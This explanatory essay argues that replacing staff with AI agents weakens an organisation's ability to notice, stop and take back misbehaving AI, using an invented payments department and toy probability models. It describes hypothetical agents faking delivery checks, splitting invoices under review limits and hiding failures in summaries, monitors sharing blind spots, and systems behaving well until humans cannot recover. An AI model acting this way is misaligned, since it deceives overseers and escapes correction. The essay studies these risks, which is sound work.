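# How replacing staff with AI could make AI misbehaviour harder to notice and to undo

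## The argument and its premises

Companies and public bodies have begun to give AI agents work that employees used to do. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using computers or other tools, such as files, email or a payment system. Most public worry is about lost jobs or the agents' mistakes, but some AI safety researchers worry that an agent could pursue goals nobody meant it to have. They argue that an organisation that has replaced its employees has lost the people who would have noticed, and in time also loses the expertise to do the work without the agent. Each round of replacement then makes it less likely that anyone corrects the system before it does lasting harm.

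*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating this argument in full, for the special case of AI companies that hand over their own research to AI agents. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* covers the part about skill, which is that people stay competent to oversee a task by practising it, and they lose that practice when AI does the task. The argument concerns AI that misbehaves, so it is narrower than the one about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people in them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* presents that loss as a danger even when the AI does what people tell it.

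### The premises in order

1. Organisations replace staff with AI agents step by step.
2. Some of those agents may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals or take actions that the developer or user did not intend.
3. Staff notice misbehaviour in the course of their ordinary work.
4. Staff carry the know-how that the organisation would need to run the function without the AI.
5. Replacing the staff removes both the noticing and the know-how.
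6. So the organisation corrects misbehaviour later than it otherwise would, or never.

The last line is the conclusion. Because it is a comparison, it would hold even if misaligned agents were very rare, though it would then hardly matter.

The fifth line also rests on the unstated assumption that nothing else takes over employees' role in noticing misbehaviour. One candidate that organisations already have is the AI monitor, an AI system that reads other AI systems' activity and flags suspected misbehaviour. Outside evaluators are another. Someone who thinks these do the job at least as well as employees can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth line.

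### A department that pays suppliers

In an invented example, a company employs 100 clerks to approve payments to suppliers. A clerk compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, then approves it or phones somebody about it. The company brings in AI agents to compare and approve the invoices, and keeps 10 people to check a sample of the agents' work and handle the cases the agents refer to them. Later it adds more agents to check the first ones, and keeps 2 people, who read summaries and sign off. If the number of invoices stays the same, each of those two people is responsible for fifty times as many as a clerk was at the start.

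Delegation means giving an AI work, review or decisions that people used to handle. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that it transfers authority and responsibility as well as tasks. In the payments department, the cut to 10 people hands over the work, and the cut to 2 hands over most of the review. The department probably also hands over some decisions without much discussion, such as which suppliers count as trusted and how large an invoice must be before a person sees it. Those decisions determine what the remaining staff see.

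Now suppose that training left the agents with a tendency to clear invoices quickly and without complaints, whether or not the goods arrived. They split large invoices so that each part falls under the limit for human review, and they record delivery checks they never made.

A company with 100 clerks in the building has many ways to discover false invoices, even though it hired none of the clerks to watch AI. One clerk might remember that the supplier went bankrupt in March. Another might have lunch with someone from the warehouse and hear that the pallets never came. A new hire might ask why one firm sends eleven invoices a week, all just under the limit.

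*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the same fact about workplaces for a different purpose. It lists finance, procurement and maintenance staff, as well as engineers, among the employees who would know about a secret large-scale AI project. Knowledge at Wharton's *Who Gets Replaced by AI and Why* advises managers to find out which roles do invisible monitoring work before automating anything, although it is referring to colleagues monitoring one another.

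The clerks also know how to do the job. They know which supplier sends everything twice, and whom to call when the ordering system goes down at the end of the month. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which practitioners pass on through practice and never fully write down. It is vulnerable to deskilling, in which people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. The two people who remain get rusty, and their successors may never have approved an invoice by hand. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry especially about people who never build the skill at all.

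From the day the clerks leave, they are no longer there to notice the AI misbehaving. Their know-how remains available for a while longer, since the company could still call some of them and ask them back.

The hundred clerks make many mistakes, and occasionally one of them steals, so replacing them could well leave the company with less fraud overall. This doesn't affect the argument, which concerns only one kind of failure, but anyone deciding whether to automate the department would want to weigh the risk of that failure against the possible reduction in fraud.

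### Why misalignment differs from a mistake

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways in which a system can become misaligned. Developers may give it a goal that only roughly matches what they want, such as "clear invoices without complaints" instead of "pay for what arrived". Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. A system can become misaligned in either way without being conscious or wishing anyone harm. The report defines even deception by its effects, as behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs.

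Ordinary errors are easier to detect than deliberate misbehaviour. If an agent misreads a smudged 1 as a 7 and overpays an invoice, its log will show a 7 where the scan shows a 1, and anyone who compares the two can see what happened. Random sampling also works for such errors. If one invoice in two hundred is wrong, a large enough random sample will contain about that share of bad ones, and a competent reviewer will find most of them. Keeping 10 people to check samples is therefore sensible for a system that only makes mistakes.

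A misaligned system might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown, because doing so helps it keep pursuing its goal. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can already produce reports that conceal failures, and reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions. In the payments department, a random sample will still include some of the split invoices, but each will look valid because the agents have ticked the delivery check. The two people at the end are even less likely to notice the problem, because agents also write the summaries they read.

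Economists call a version of this the principal-agent problem. One party delegates a task to another whose motives differ, and the second party may withhold information, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Companies have long dealt with this among their human employees, and one old remedy is to make sure that news reaches the boss by more than one route. The clerk's lunch with the warehouse worker was such a route, and the company didn't have to arrange or pay for it. The company could also create one deliberately, for instance by giving an AI monitor the warehouse's own records, which the payment agents cannot edit. How much the clerks add depends a good deal on whether the company does that.

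Clerks also differ in their habits, so a trick that gets past one may not get past another. Agents that run on the same underlying model may all fail in the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises this problem of shared weaknesses for AI deployments in general. Pistillo and colleagues add that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

It can be very hard to tell misalignment from error in a single case. An agent that records a delivery check it never made may be covering something up, or it may have mistakenly produced a plausible line of text instead of a real result, which is a common fault in such systems. The log entry is the same either way. Only a pattern, such as false checks that cluster on invoices just under the review limit, would point to one explanation over the other.

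### Noticing, being heard, stopping, taking back

Correction means noticing the misbehaviour, being heard, stopping the system and taking the function back, in time to prevent lasting harm. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, instead describe a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and go through how each can break down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the sequence detect, understand, decide, intervene. The division used here is more useful for an argument about staff because it separates switching a system off from getting the work done afterwards. It also separates noticing a problem from being heard, and people in organisations often notice problems but can't get anyone to act on them.

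**Noticing** happens when a person or a system recognises that an AI is misbehaving. It can fail even when many people are present, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer who has seen nine hundred good invoices in a row will probably approve the next one without checking it properly. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) separates this behaviour from its structural cause, which is that automation leaves people with monitoring, the task they do worst, and from the institutional habit of rubber-stamping. Training might reduce the bias but would leave the structural cause in place, because the reviewer's job would still be monitoring.

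Most descriptions of oversight skip the step of **being heard**. When the clerk with the friend in the warehouse goes to her manager, the manager looks at a screen that shows a tick beside every delivery. She may not go at all if she doesn't expect the organisation to act. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this expectation among several influences on whistleblowing. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation to describe a gap in rank or experience, which may keep the junior person quiet when it is large. An AI monitor has no career to worry about, but people can still fail to act on its flags. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. A monitor can cut the first to almost nothing without shortening the other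 two.

**Stopping** means halting the AI system, whether or not anyone can then do its work. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reviewers who know that something is wrong also need time to weigh what they see, permission to step in, and a practical way to change the outcome. One of the last two people in the payments department might have excellent evidence but no permission to suspend the agents. Stopping can also come too late, since shutting off an agent does not recover money it has already paid to a sham supplier. Tomašev and colleagues use financial trades as an example of irreversible tasks that call for tighter limits.

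**Taking back** means returning the function to people, or to another system they trust, while the work continues. Suppose the finance director believes the clerk and switches the agents off on Monday. By Wednesday there are thousands of unpaid invoices, the two remaining employees can process perhaps a hundred a day, and a supplier of something essential has stopped shipping. On Thursday the director switches the agents back on and promises to monitor them more closely. Noticing, hearing and stopping all worked, but taking back failed. An organisation in this position still has its legal authority and physical access, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks whether delegation remains reversible in practice. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for this problem, in which removing an AI system does not restore the human capacity it displaced.

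Rules on oversight tend not to require an organisation to keep people who could do the work themselves. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the EU's AI Act, overseers must be able to monitor a system, interpret its outputs, intervene, and reverse, override or disregard what it produces, but their summary includes no requirement to keep such staff. These people may not be strictly necessary, since agents from another supplier could take over the invoices, provided the company has some reason to trust those agents more than the ones it has just switched off. A payments department is also far from the loss of control described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it.

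Each step can fail on its own, but the failures can also make one another more likely. For example, a director who knows that the company cannot pay its suppliers without the agents has a reason not to want to hear about the warehouse.

### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

The first five premises are at least partly empirical. The evidence for step-by-step replacement is employment data, surveys of employers and what AI companies publish about their own operations. Headcount alone is not enough, because a company can keep all its staff and still move the review to AI agents.

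Laboratory tests and records of real incidents are evidence on whether some agents are misaligned. The premise is only that some may be, so a few clear cases would be enough to support it. It is much harder to establish how common misaligned agents are, because a system that hides misbehaviour from its users also hides it from researchers.

The claim that staff notice misbehaviour during ordinary work is hard to test. Incident records can show who raised the alarm, but they include only the incidents that somebody noticed. Experimenters can instead plant errors and count how many people find them. However, planted errors are mostly obvious, nobody is covering them up, and the task tells people to look for them.

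Researchers can assess know-how by measuring how well people, such as doctors and pilots, work unaided after a period of working with a machine. They can also study what organisations found missing when they tried to take work back. Evidence from older kinds of automation is relevant because the claim is about people and their skills.

Replacing staff removes what they did, almost by definition, but whether something else supplies it is an open question. The most direct test would compare how well employees and AI monitors detect the same hidden flaws. Pistillo and colleagues propose a related measure for AI companies, the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

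If the premises hold and nothing makes up for the lost staff, AI misbehaviour will be corrected later, but the argument doesn't show how much later. The best evidence would come from following one function as its headcount fell and timing each correction, from the first bad action until the work was again being done by people or systems that could be trusted. Without that evidence, one has to combine estimates of the separate steps, made in hospitals, cockpits and software companies.

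## Theory: how fewer staff lowers the chance of correction

The claim that replacing staff makes an organisation harder to correct draws on a broader theory about why institutions serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the term, argues that governments, companies and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because they could not run without people. People steer these institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also steer them less visibly through their work, because every tax office, factory and army depends on workers who have interests and scruples of their own.

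The paper's argument has six steps. Institutions broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. They do so because people deliberately control them and because they depend on human labour and thought. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both influences weaken. AI may also follow an institution's existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. The problem then spreads, since a company that no longer needs workers can use its growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually, people may be unable to affect what happens to them, or even to secure their own survival.

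A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs them to agree. Kulveit and colleagues count the ability of officials and soldiers to question or refuse orders among the things that restrain a state. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes the same point about bureaucrats and soldiers who refuse orders or carry them out very slowly. On a smaller scale, a payments clerk can refuse to approve an invoice for pallets that never arrived.

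Human staff don't guarantee that an institution behaves well. Many clerks approve invoices they should question, many soldiers fire when they shouldn't, and institutions full of people have done terrible things. The theory depends only on the claim that people sometimes refuse to take part in wrongdoing, and that an institution without people loses this check.

There is a gap between this theory, which doesn't assume misaligned agents, and the argument about staff, which does. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors wrote that the process is interesting partly because it probably raises the risk of an AI takeover, as races between developers do but more generally, and conceded that the paper does little to explain the connection.

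In a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each deployment. He added that AI will probably take over much of that labour as well.

### Disempowerment spirals

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a more general mechanism, the disempowerment spiral. This is a feedback loop in which a threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it. The main example is a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and its reputation keeps everyone else quiet. Each success leaves the city less able to prevent the next one. The paper also mentions companies with a toxic culture,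 which drive away the employees most able to fix it.

The capacity to respond can be divided into three parts. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what would help. Implementation capacity is the ability to carry out that solution, and coordination capacity is the ability of a group to act together. Noticing AI misbehaviour takes reasoning capacity, stopping and undoing it take implementation capacity, and getting a warning heard depends on coordination capacity.

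Losing staff reduces all of these, but this becomes a spiral only if the reduced capacity leads to further losses. Misaligned agents could cause that without planning to. If they hide their failures, the finance director sees a cheap system with clean records and cuts the remaining 10 people to 2, who then notice even less of the misbehaviour. If the system made ordinary mistakes instead, suppliers would call to complain, and the director would probably postpone the cut.

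A spiral has a critical threshold, past which the victim can no longer recover without outside help. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt expect this point to come well before the worst damage, and they doubt that anyone can usually say when it was. For the payments department, it might be the month when the last few clerks who understood the ordering system took jobs elsewhere. The company would notice nothing different that month and would find out only when it tried to take the work back.

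It is unclear how often this happens. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument for their larger claim that most threats to humanity's survival would involve such a spiral. Their examples are mostly of decline, but some cities have beaten organised crime. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related complaint that gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back, such as organised resistance. Feedback could hold back the danger in a company too. Its auditor might refuse to sign the accounts, or a scandal at a competitor might prompt its managers to rehire their old clerks. Jedlička's historical examples concern whole societies, and they show that resistance can change the course of a technology, but not that it would come in time.

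### A simple model with invented numbers

A small model shows how noticing misbehaviour interacts with having the know-how to correct it. All its inputs are invented, so the results illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

Suppose the payment agents start misbehaving today, while n people still work in the department. Each person has a 2% chance per month of noticing and reporting the problem, independently of everyone else. The chance that all of them miss it in a given month is 0.98^n, so the department's monthly chance of a report is

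q = 1 − 0.98^n

This comes to 87% for 100 people, 18% for 10 and 4% for 2. On average, the first report takes a little over a month with 100 people, five and a half months with 10, and just over two years with 2.

Meanwhile the company is losing its ability to do the work without the agents, as former clerks move away and the remaining staff get out of practice. Suppose the chance that it could still take the work back halves every 12 months. Each month, that chance shrinks to a fraction r of what it was, where

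r = 2^(−1/12) ≈ 0.944

Correction succeeds if the first report comes while the company can still take the work back. The chance that the first report comes in month k is q(1 − q)^(k−1), and the chance that taking back is still possible by then is r^k. Multiplying these and adding up the results for every month gives the overall chance of correction:

P = qr / (1 − (1 − q)r)

The answer is about 94% with 100 people, 75% with 10 and 40% with 2.

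The chance of correction falls much faster when few staff remain. Cutting staff from 100 to 50 lowers it only from 94% to 91%, because 50 people still usually notice within a month or two. Cutting from 10 to 2 lowers it by 35 percentage points. A company that halves the department and sees no ill effects has therefore learned little about what will happen when it removes the last few people.

### Adding an AI monitor

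If the two remaining people also have an AI monitor with a 90% chance each month of catching the misbehaviour, the chance of correction rises from 40% to 94%, the same as with 100 clerks. On these numbers, the company has replaced 98 people with software and is no worse at correcting its agents. The argument that fewer staff lowers the chance of correction therefore holds only if something is wrong with this calculation.

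The usual answer is that the monitor might have a blind spot. Suppose it can never detect 30% of the kinds of misbehaviour, perhaps because it runs on the same underlying model as the agents and accepts the same false delivery checks. In those cases only the company's two people can catch the misbehaviour, and the chance of correction is 40%. In the other 70% the chance is still 94%, so the average is 78%.

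A blind spot lowers the chance of correction more than the same number of random misses. This monitor catches 63% of cases in its first month, which is 90% of the 70% it can detect. Another monitor might also catch 63% a month but miss the rest at random, so it could still catch them the next month. With that monitor and two people, the chance of correction would be 92%. A company can't tell from a single catch rate which kind of monitor it has.

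How much the staff help also depends on the monitor's blind spot. If the monitor can see everything, keeping 100 people instead of 2 makes almost no difference. If it is blind to 30% of cases, keeping 10 people instead of 2 raises the chance of correction from 78% to 88%. These figures assume that the staff can see what the monitor can't. If the two employees rely on the monitor's reports and share its blind spot entirely, the chance of correction drops from 78% to 66%, and their presence makes essentially no difference.

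Dung and Mai argue that layers of AI safety measures work well together only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. Buying the monitor from a different supplier may help less than one would hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same claims, and using different model families made their errors less correlated but did not remove their shared blind spot. Judging fixed claims is simpler than watching an agent at work, so the result applies only loosely to monitoring.

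The other important input is how fast know-how disappears. The table gives the chance of correction if the chance that the company can take the work back halves every 3, 12 or 36 months.

| Who is watching | Halves every 3 months | Every 12 months | Every 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 77% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 people | 41% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 people | 13% | 40% | 67% |
| 2 people and a monitor | 78% | 94% | 98% |
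| 2 people and a monitor blind to 30% of cases | 58% | 78% | 89% |

Slower decay of know-how helps most where noticing is slow. If the know-how lasts three times as long, the chance of correction with two people and no monitor rises from 40% to 67%, even though they are no better at spotting fraud. In the column with the fastest decay, 100 people do only about as well as 10 people in the middle column.

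Two people could accept this whole model and still disagree about whether to replace the clerks. One might think that monitors miss little and that a company can relearn a lost function quickly. The other might think that the monitors will miss whatever the agents are best at hiding, and that the know-how will be gone within a year. Better evidence could settle these factual disagreements.

### What the model leaves out

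The model applies the same rate of decay to every row, which probably makes the small department look better than it should. A hundred people who still approve some invoices themselves would forget more slowly than two people who read summaries. If know-how halves every 36 months in the large department and every 12 months in the small one, the figures are 98% and 40%.

The formula also assumes that people notice things independently, which overstates the large department's chance of catching a problem. All 100 clerks look at the same screens with the same ticks on them. If 30% of cases leave no trace that any clerk could find, the chance that at least one of the 100 notices a problem is only 66%, well below the figure for two people with an imperfect monitor. The clerks' advantage depends on varied sources of information, such as the friend in the warehouse. A hundred people who all work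 from home and see only the agents' records would add much less than the formula suggests.

Staffing could change the 2% figure as well. The last two people each have far more invoices to look after, so they would probably each notice a smaller share of what goes wrong. But people in a large department may assume that somebody else has already reported a problem.

Correction also depends on whether staff report what they notice and whether managers act on it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers it examined were employees of the organisation at fault, and that 57% to 67% faced retaliation. The share of employees is high partly because people rarely call an outsider a whistleblower. The rate of retaliation is a good reason to think that staff keep quiet about some of what they notice. If managers ignore half of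 all reports at random, the chance of correction falls from 94% to 91% with 100 people and from 40% to 25% with 2. The chance falls less in a large department because someone else will soon raise the same problem, but this doesn't help if one manager ignores everybody.

Finally, the only thing lost over time in the model is the ability to take the work back. Real misbehaviour can also do irreversible harm before anyone finds it. Adding a 5% monthly chance of such harm lowers the results to 88%, 61% and 26%. If all the harm happens on the first afternoon, the number of clerks hardly matters, and protection has to come from limits the company set in advance, such as a cap on how much an agent can pay out in a day.

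### A misaligned AI might wait

A more serious problem is that the model assumes the agents misbehave where somebody could see it. A sufficiently capable misaligned system might behave perfectly until nobody could stop it, and until then the clerks would have nothing to notice, however many there were.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, explains how training might produce a system that seeks influence. Training favours systems that score well on some measure of performance, and a system that wants influence will try to score well because that is how it gets more important work. Testing harder for good behaviour doesn't necessarily help, since an influence-seeking system will try to do well on those tests too. Such systems would mostly be useful and look harmless until people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", after which the systems would no longer benefit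 from behaving well.

The model can include concealment by having the agents behave well for the first 24 months. By then the company's chance of being able to take the work back has fallen to 25%, and the overall chance of correction is 23% with 100 people and 10% with 2. But if the company's know-how halves only every 36 months, the chance with 2 people is 42%, which is higher than with 100 people and a faster loss of know-how. Concealment therefore weakens the argument about noticing and makes the argument about know-how more important.

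People's know-how might even prevent the misbehaviour. In Christiano's account, AI systems turn against people once people can no longer recover, so the systems have a reason to keep behaving while people can still manage without them, though I wouldn't want to rely on this for long.

This safety would be fragile, because it depends on the system's own estimate of whether people could cope. Christiano expects the turn to come at a moment of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when coping is hardest. One company's reserve of trained clerks also does little about a failure that hits thousands of companies in the same week.

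Many misaligned systems would also be less patient than this. Christiano expects occasional earlier failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. The payment agents in the invented example learned to clear invoices quickly and have no long-term plan. Staff could catch systems like these. The drawback is that if staff stop every small failure, the medium-sized one that would have alarmed everybody may never happen.

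An AI monitor that reads an agent's activity has no advantage over a clerk while the agent is concealing its intentions, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. Christiano calls automated defences "immune systems" and argues that they work only while they can outthink the systems they are meant to suppress. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the defences have to be AI as well, and training could make them influence-seeking too. Monitors that examine a model's internal workings might avoid part of this problem if they can detect an intention before the agent acts on it.

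So the objection holds for a very capable and patient system, and more staff would not notice its misbehaviour any earlier. The argument about staff applies best to systems that are misaligned but clumsy, or that have to misbehave in small ways before they can misbehave in large ones.

### Aligned AI might warn its owners

Another objection is that leaders about to lose control could ask an AI about it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power when truthful, superintelligent assistants could warn them. A critic in the online discussion similarly argued that if AI advisers predicted that an arrangement would leave people powerless, people would choose another.

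The replies in that discussion were mostly about competition. One participant thought that a company that stopped to take advice would lose to companies that let AI decide, since AI systems could simulate a whole meeting in seconds. The critic answered that this missed the point, because leaders could let AI run everything and still ask it now and then whether they were about to lose control. That seems right, since asking takes little effort, though acting on the answer may be harder. The author who had conceded the gap in the paper noted that a chief executive can shut down a harmful department but would find it much harder to stop a harmful practice that every competitor has also adopted.

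The finance director can ask an AI whether the suppliers are real, but the answer is only as reliable as that AI. If it shares the payment agents' flaw, it will report that the suppliers are real. If it doesn't, it is in effect an AI monitor without a blind spot, a case the model already covers, with a 94% chance of correction. The objection therefore assumes that at least one capable AI is trustworthy and that the company knows which one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges this, and is much more sympathetic to the worry if nobody has solved alignment.

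The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun and have powerful AI to help. Partial misalignment may not last long either. AI systems that are aligned enough will help to improve alignment further, and people will probably notice the flaws in systems that aren't deceptive, because those systems won't hide them. This expectation is reasonable for visible flaws, but it is weaker where the capacity to respond shrinks along with the time remaining, as in the situation Douglas and Cotton-Barratt describe. Two years of warning would help a company that still employs its clerks much more than one that would have to spend those years training new ones.

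Refusing to hand over decisions to AI might itself be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI could do better on every count. Keeping 100 clerks forever as insurance against a fault the agents don't have would be wasteful, and possibly harmful if the clerks make worse decisions. But a company has to choose how many clerks to keep before it knows whether the agents have the fault.

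### Power might end up with a few people

Some critics accept that AI will push most people out of institutions, but expect power to go to other people. Shareholders would still own companies, officials would still hold office, and both would want to keep what they have. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that, if alignment is solved, disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

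This objection has some force against *Gradual Disempowerment*, because that paper is about humanity as a whole losing influence. It is weaker against the narrower argument about staff, which already assumes that some of the AI is misaligned. An owner with full legal control of a company is still in trouble if the AI agents are hiding things and no staff are left who can pay the suppliers.

The two dangers also share a cause. Forethought points out that a perfectly aligned AI is still catastrophic if it loyally serves someone staging a coup. In the payments department, a finance director who wanted to pay a sham supplier owned by his brother used to need a clerk willing to ignore the fraud. With obedient agents and two people reading summaries, he only has to give the instruction.

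## Theory: why supervisors lose the skill to supervise

When a company's clerks leave, their know-how goes with them, and the people who stay can lose it too. The classic account of how this happens is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators in process plants and cockpits. She argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its human operator, who by then is badly prepared for the job.

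### The operator's remaining work

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks need skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant themselves.

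Taking over is hard for someone out of practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, such as a higher temperature, they make a few adjustments and it settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Manual skill fades without use, so veterans who have spent years watching screens may perform like beginners, and may not know whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also take over only when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

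Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in a similar way, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. They build this kind of knowledge only by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that. She noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, whereas someone who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

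Watching an automated system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

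Bainbridge thought it was a more serious problem that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, and faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Practice wouldn't help much, because even a highly skilled operator couldn't keep up. So the loss of skill matters only for failures that a practised person would have caught, which probably include many kinds of misbehaviour. For example, someone who knows a payments department's suppliers can still find out that no pallets arrived, however clever the department's agents are.

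An automatic controller can also mask a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the problem is out of control. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should therefore fail obviously. Engineers can try to build a controller that way, but a misaligned agent that covers up its failures does the opposite.

Office staff have more time to respond than pilots do. A reviewer can spend an afternoon on a suspicious invoice, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Her points about reflexes and taking over suddenly from a machine therefore apply only weakly to a payments department, but her points about attention, and about knowledge that grows only through use, apply much better.

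She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators would have welcomed the manual work. At one automated plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Plants that almost never fail also have to spend the most on training, even though it seems least necessary there, because their operators don't get the practice that frequent alarms give operators elsewhere.

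A company can lose skill in this way without dismissing anyone. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to write 8,356 scenarios of how AI agents could cause harm in particular job tasks, then added some real cases. In 21.3% of the total, the harm was that workers lost skills and the ability to oversee the agents. Most of these cases involved an agent assisting a worker instead of doing the task alone. Workers who rated a sample found the scenarios plausible, but the percentage reflects what the model wrote, so it doesn't show how often skills fade in real workplaces.

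The claim is also only about losing particular skills, which is narrower than the fear that AI makes people worse at thinking in general. A clerk can forget how the ordering system works and still reason as well as ever. Experiments, and field studies of doctors and pilots, can measure this narrower loss. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model the general decline mathematically in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, but they call an irreversible decline an open question because the existing studies are short or show only correlations.

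### Keeping the right to decide and losing the decision

A supervisor who has lost the skill to supervise usually still approves the work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an economic model of this situation, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Top executives, for example, have the right to reject their divisions' projects but often approve whatever the divisions send them.

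The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who investigates the options and proposes one. In the paper the agent is a person, such as a division manager, but an AI agent can fill the same role. The principal's best option is worth B to her. With probability E, she finds out which option that is and picks it. With probability e, the agent learns what each option would bring and proposes its favourite. That favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far the two share interests.

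If only the agent is informed, the principal approves its proposal, because αB is better than nothing and some of the options are bad enough that choosing blindly would be a mistake. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose a finance director is choosing suppliers and the best choice is worth $100 (all the numbers in this example are invented). At first she knows the market fairly well (E = 0.6), and the agent is informed half the time (e = 0.5). A few years later she is out of practice (E = 0.1) and the agent has improved (e = 0.95).

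| | At first | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| She picks the supplier | 60% | 10% |
| The agent picks and she approves | 20% | 85.5% |
| Nobody is informed, so nothing happens | 20% | 4.5% |
| Her expected gain if α = 0.9 | $78 | $87 |
| Her expected gain if α = 0.2 | $64 | $27 |

With α at 0.9, her later gain is 10 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 90, or about $87, which is more than she gained at first. With α at 0.2, she loses more than half of her original gain. The break-even point is an α of about 0.76. α doesn't affect how often the agent's choice prevails. The director signs every contract throughout, but the agent chooses a quarter of them at first and about nine in ten later.

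Aghion and Tirole note that it matters who holds formal authority only when both the supervisor and the agent are informed. If the supervisor isn't informed, she approves the agent's proposal, and if the agent isn't informed, there is no proposal for her to overrule. Both are informed in 30% of decisions at first and in 9.5% later. She can compare the agent's choice with her own only in those decisions, so as they become rarer she will take longer to find out whether α is 0.9 or 0.2, unless bad results show up by themselves.

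It can be sensible for her to let her knowledge decline. Being informed gets her B instead of an average of eαB, so it is worth (1 − αe)B, and in the model she stops investigating when the gain from a little more effort no longer justifies it. If α is 0.9, the value of being informed falls from $55 per decision at first to $14.50 later, whereas if α is 0.2, it is still $81 later. But she can act only on her estimate of α. If she mistakes a misaligned agent for an aligned one, she will value being informed at $14.50 when it is worth $81, and an agent that behaves well whenever she looks will encourage that mistake.

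Overwork has a similar effect. A principal with too many activities to supervise has little time to learn about each one, so she ends up approving many projects she wouldn't have chosen. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors.

The model probably understates the problem with AI agents. In the model, the principal's loss of control has a benefit, because employees show more initiative when they expect her to intervene less. An AI agent presumably doesn't need that encouragement. The principal in the model can also become informed by putting effort into the decision at hand, whereas a director whose expertise has lapsed may need months of practice first.

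A misaligned agent might also favour an option that is worse than nothing, such as a sham supplier. The original model rules this out by keeping α above zero. If α were −0.5, the director's initial gain of $50 would become a loss of about $33. She would do better to refuse every proposal she couldn't judge herself, which would still leave her with $10, but she would have to know what kind of agent she had.

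But an uninformed principal can sometimes protect herself. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which she withholds approval until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that its proposal isn't harmful. This would work for the finance director only if the agent couldn't tamper with the source of the evidence.

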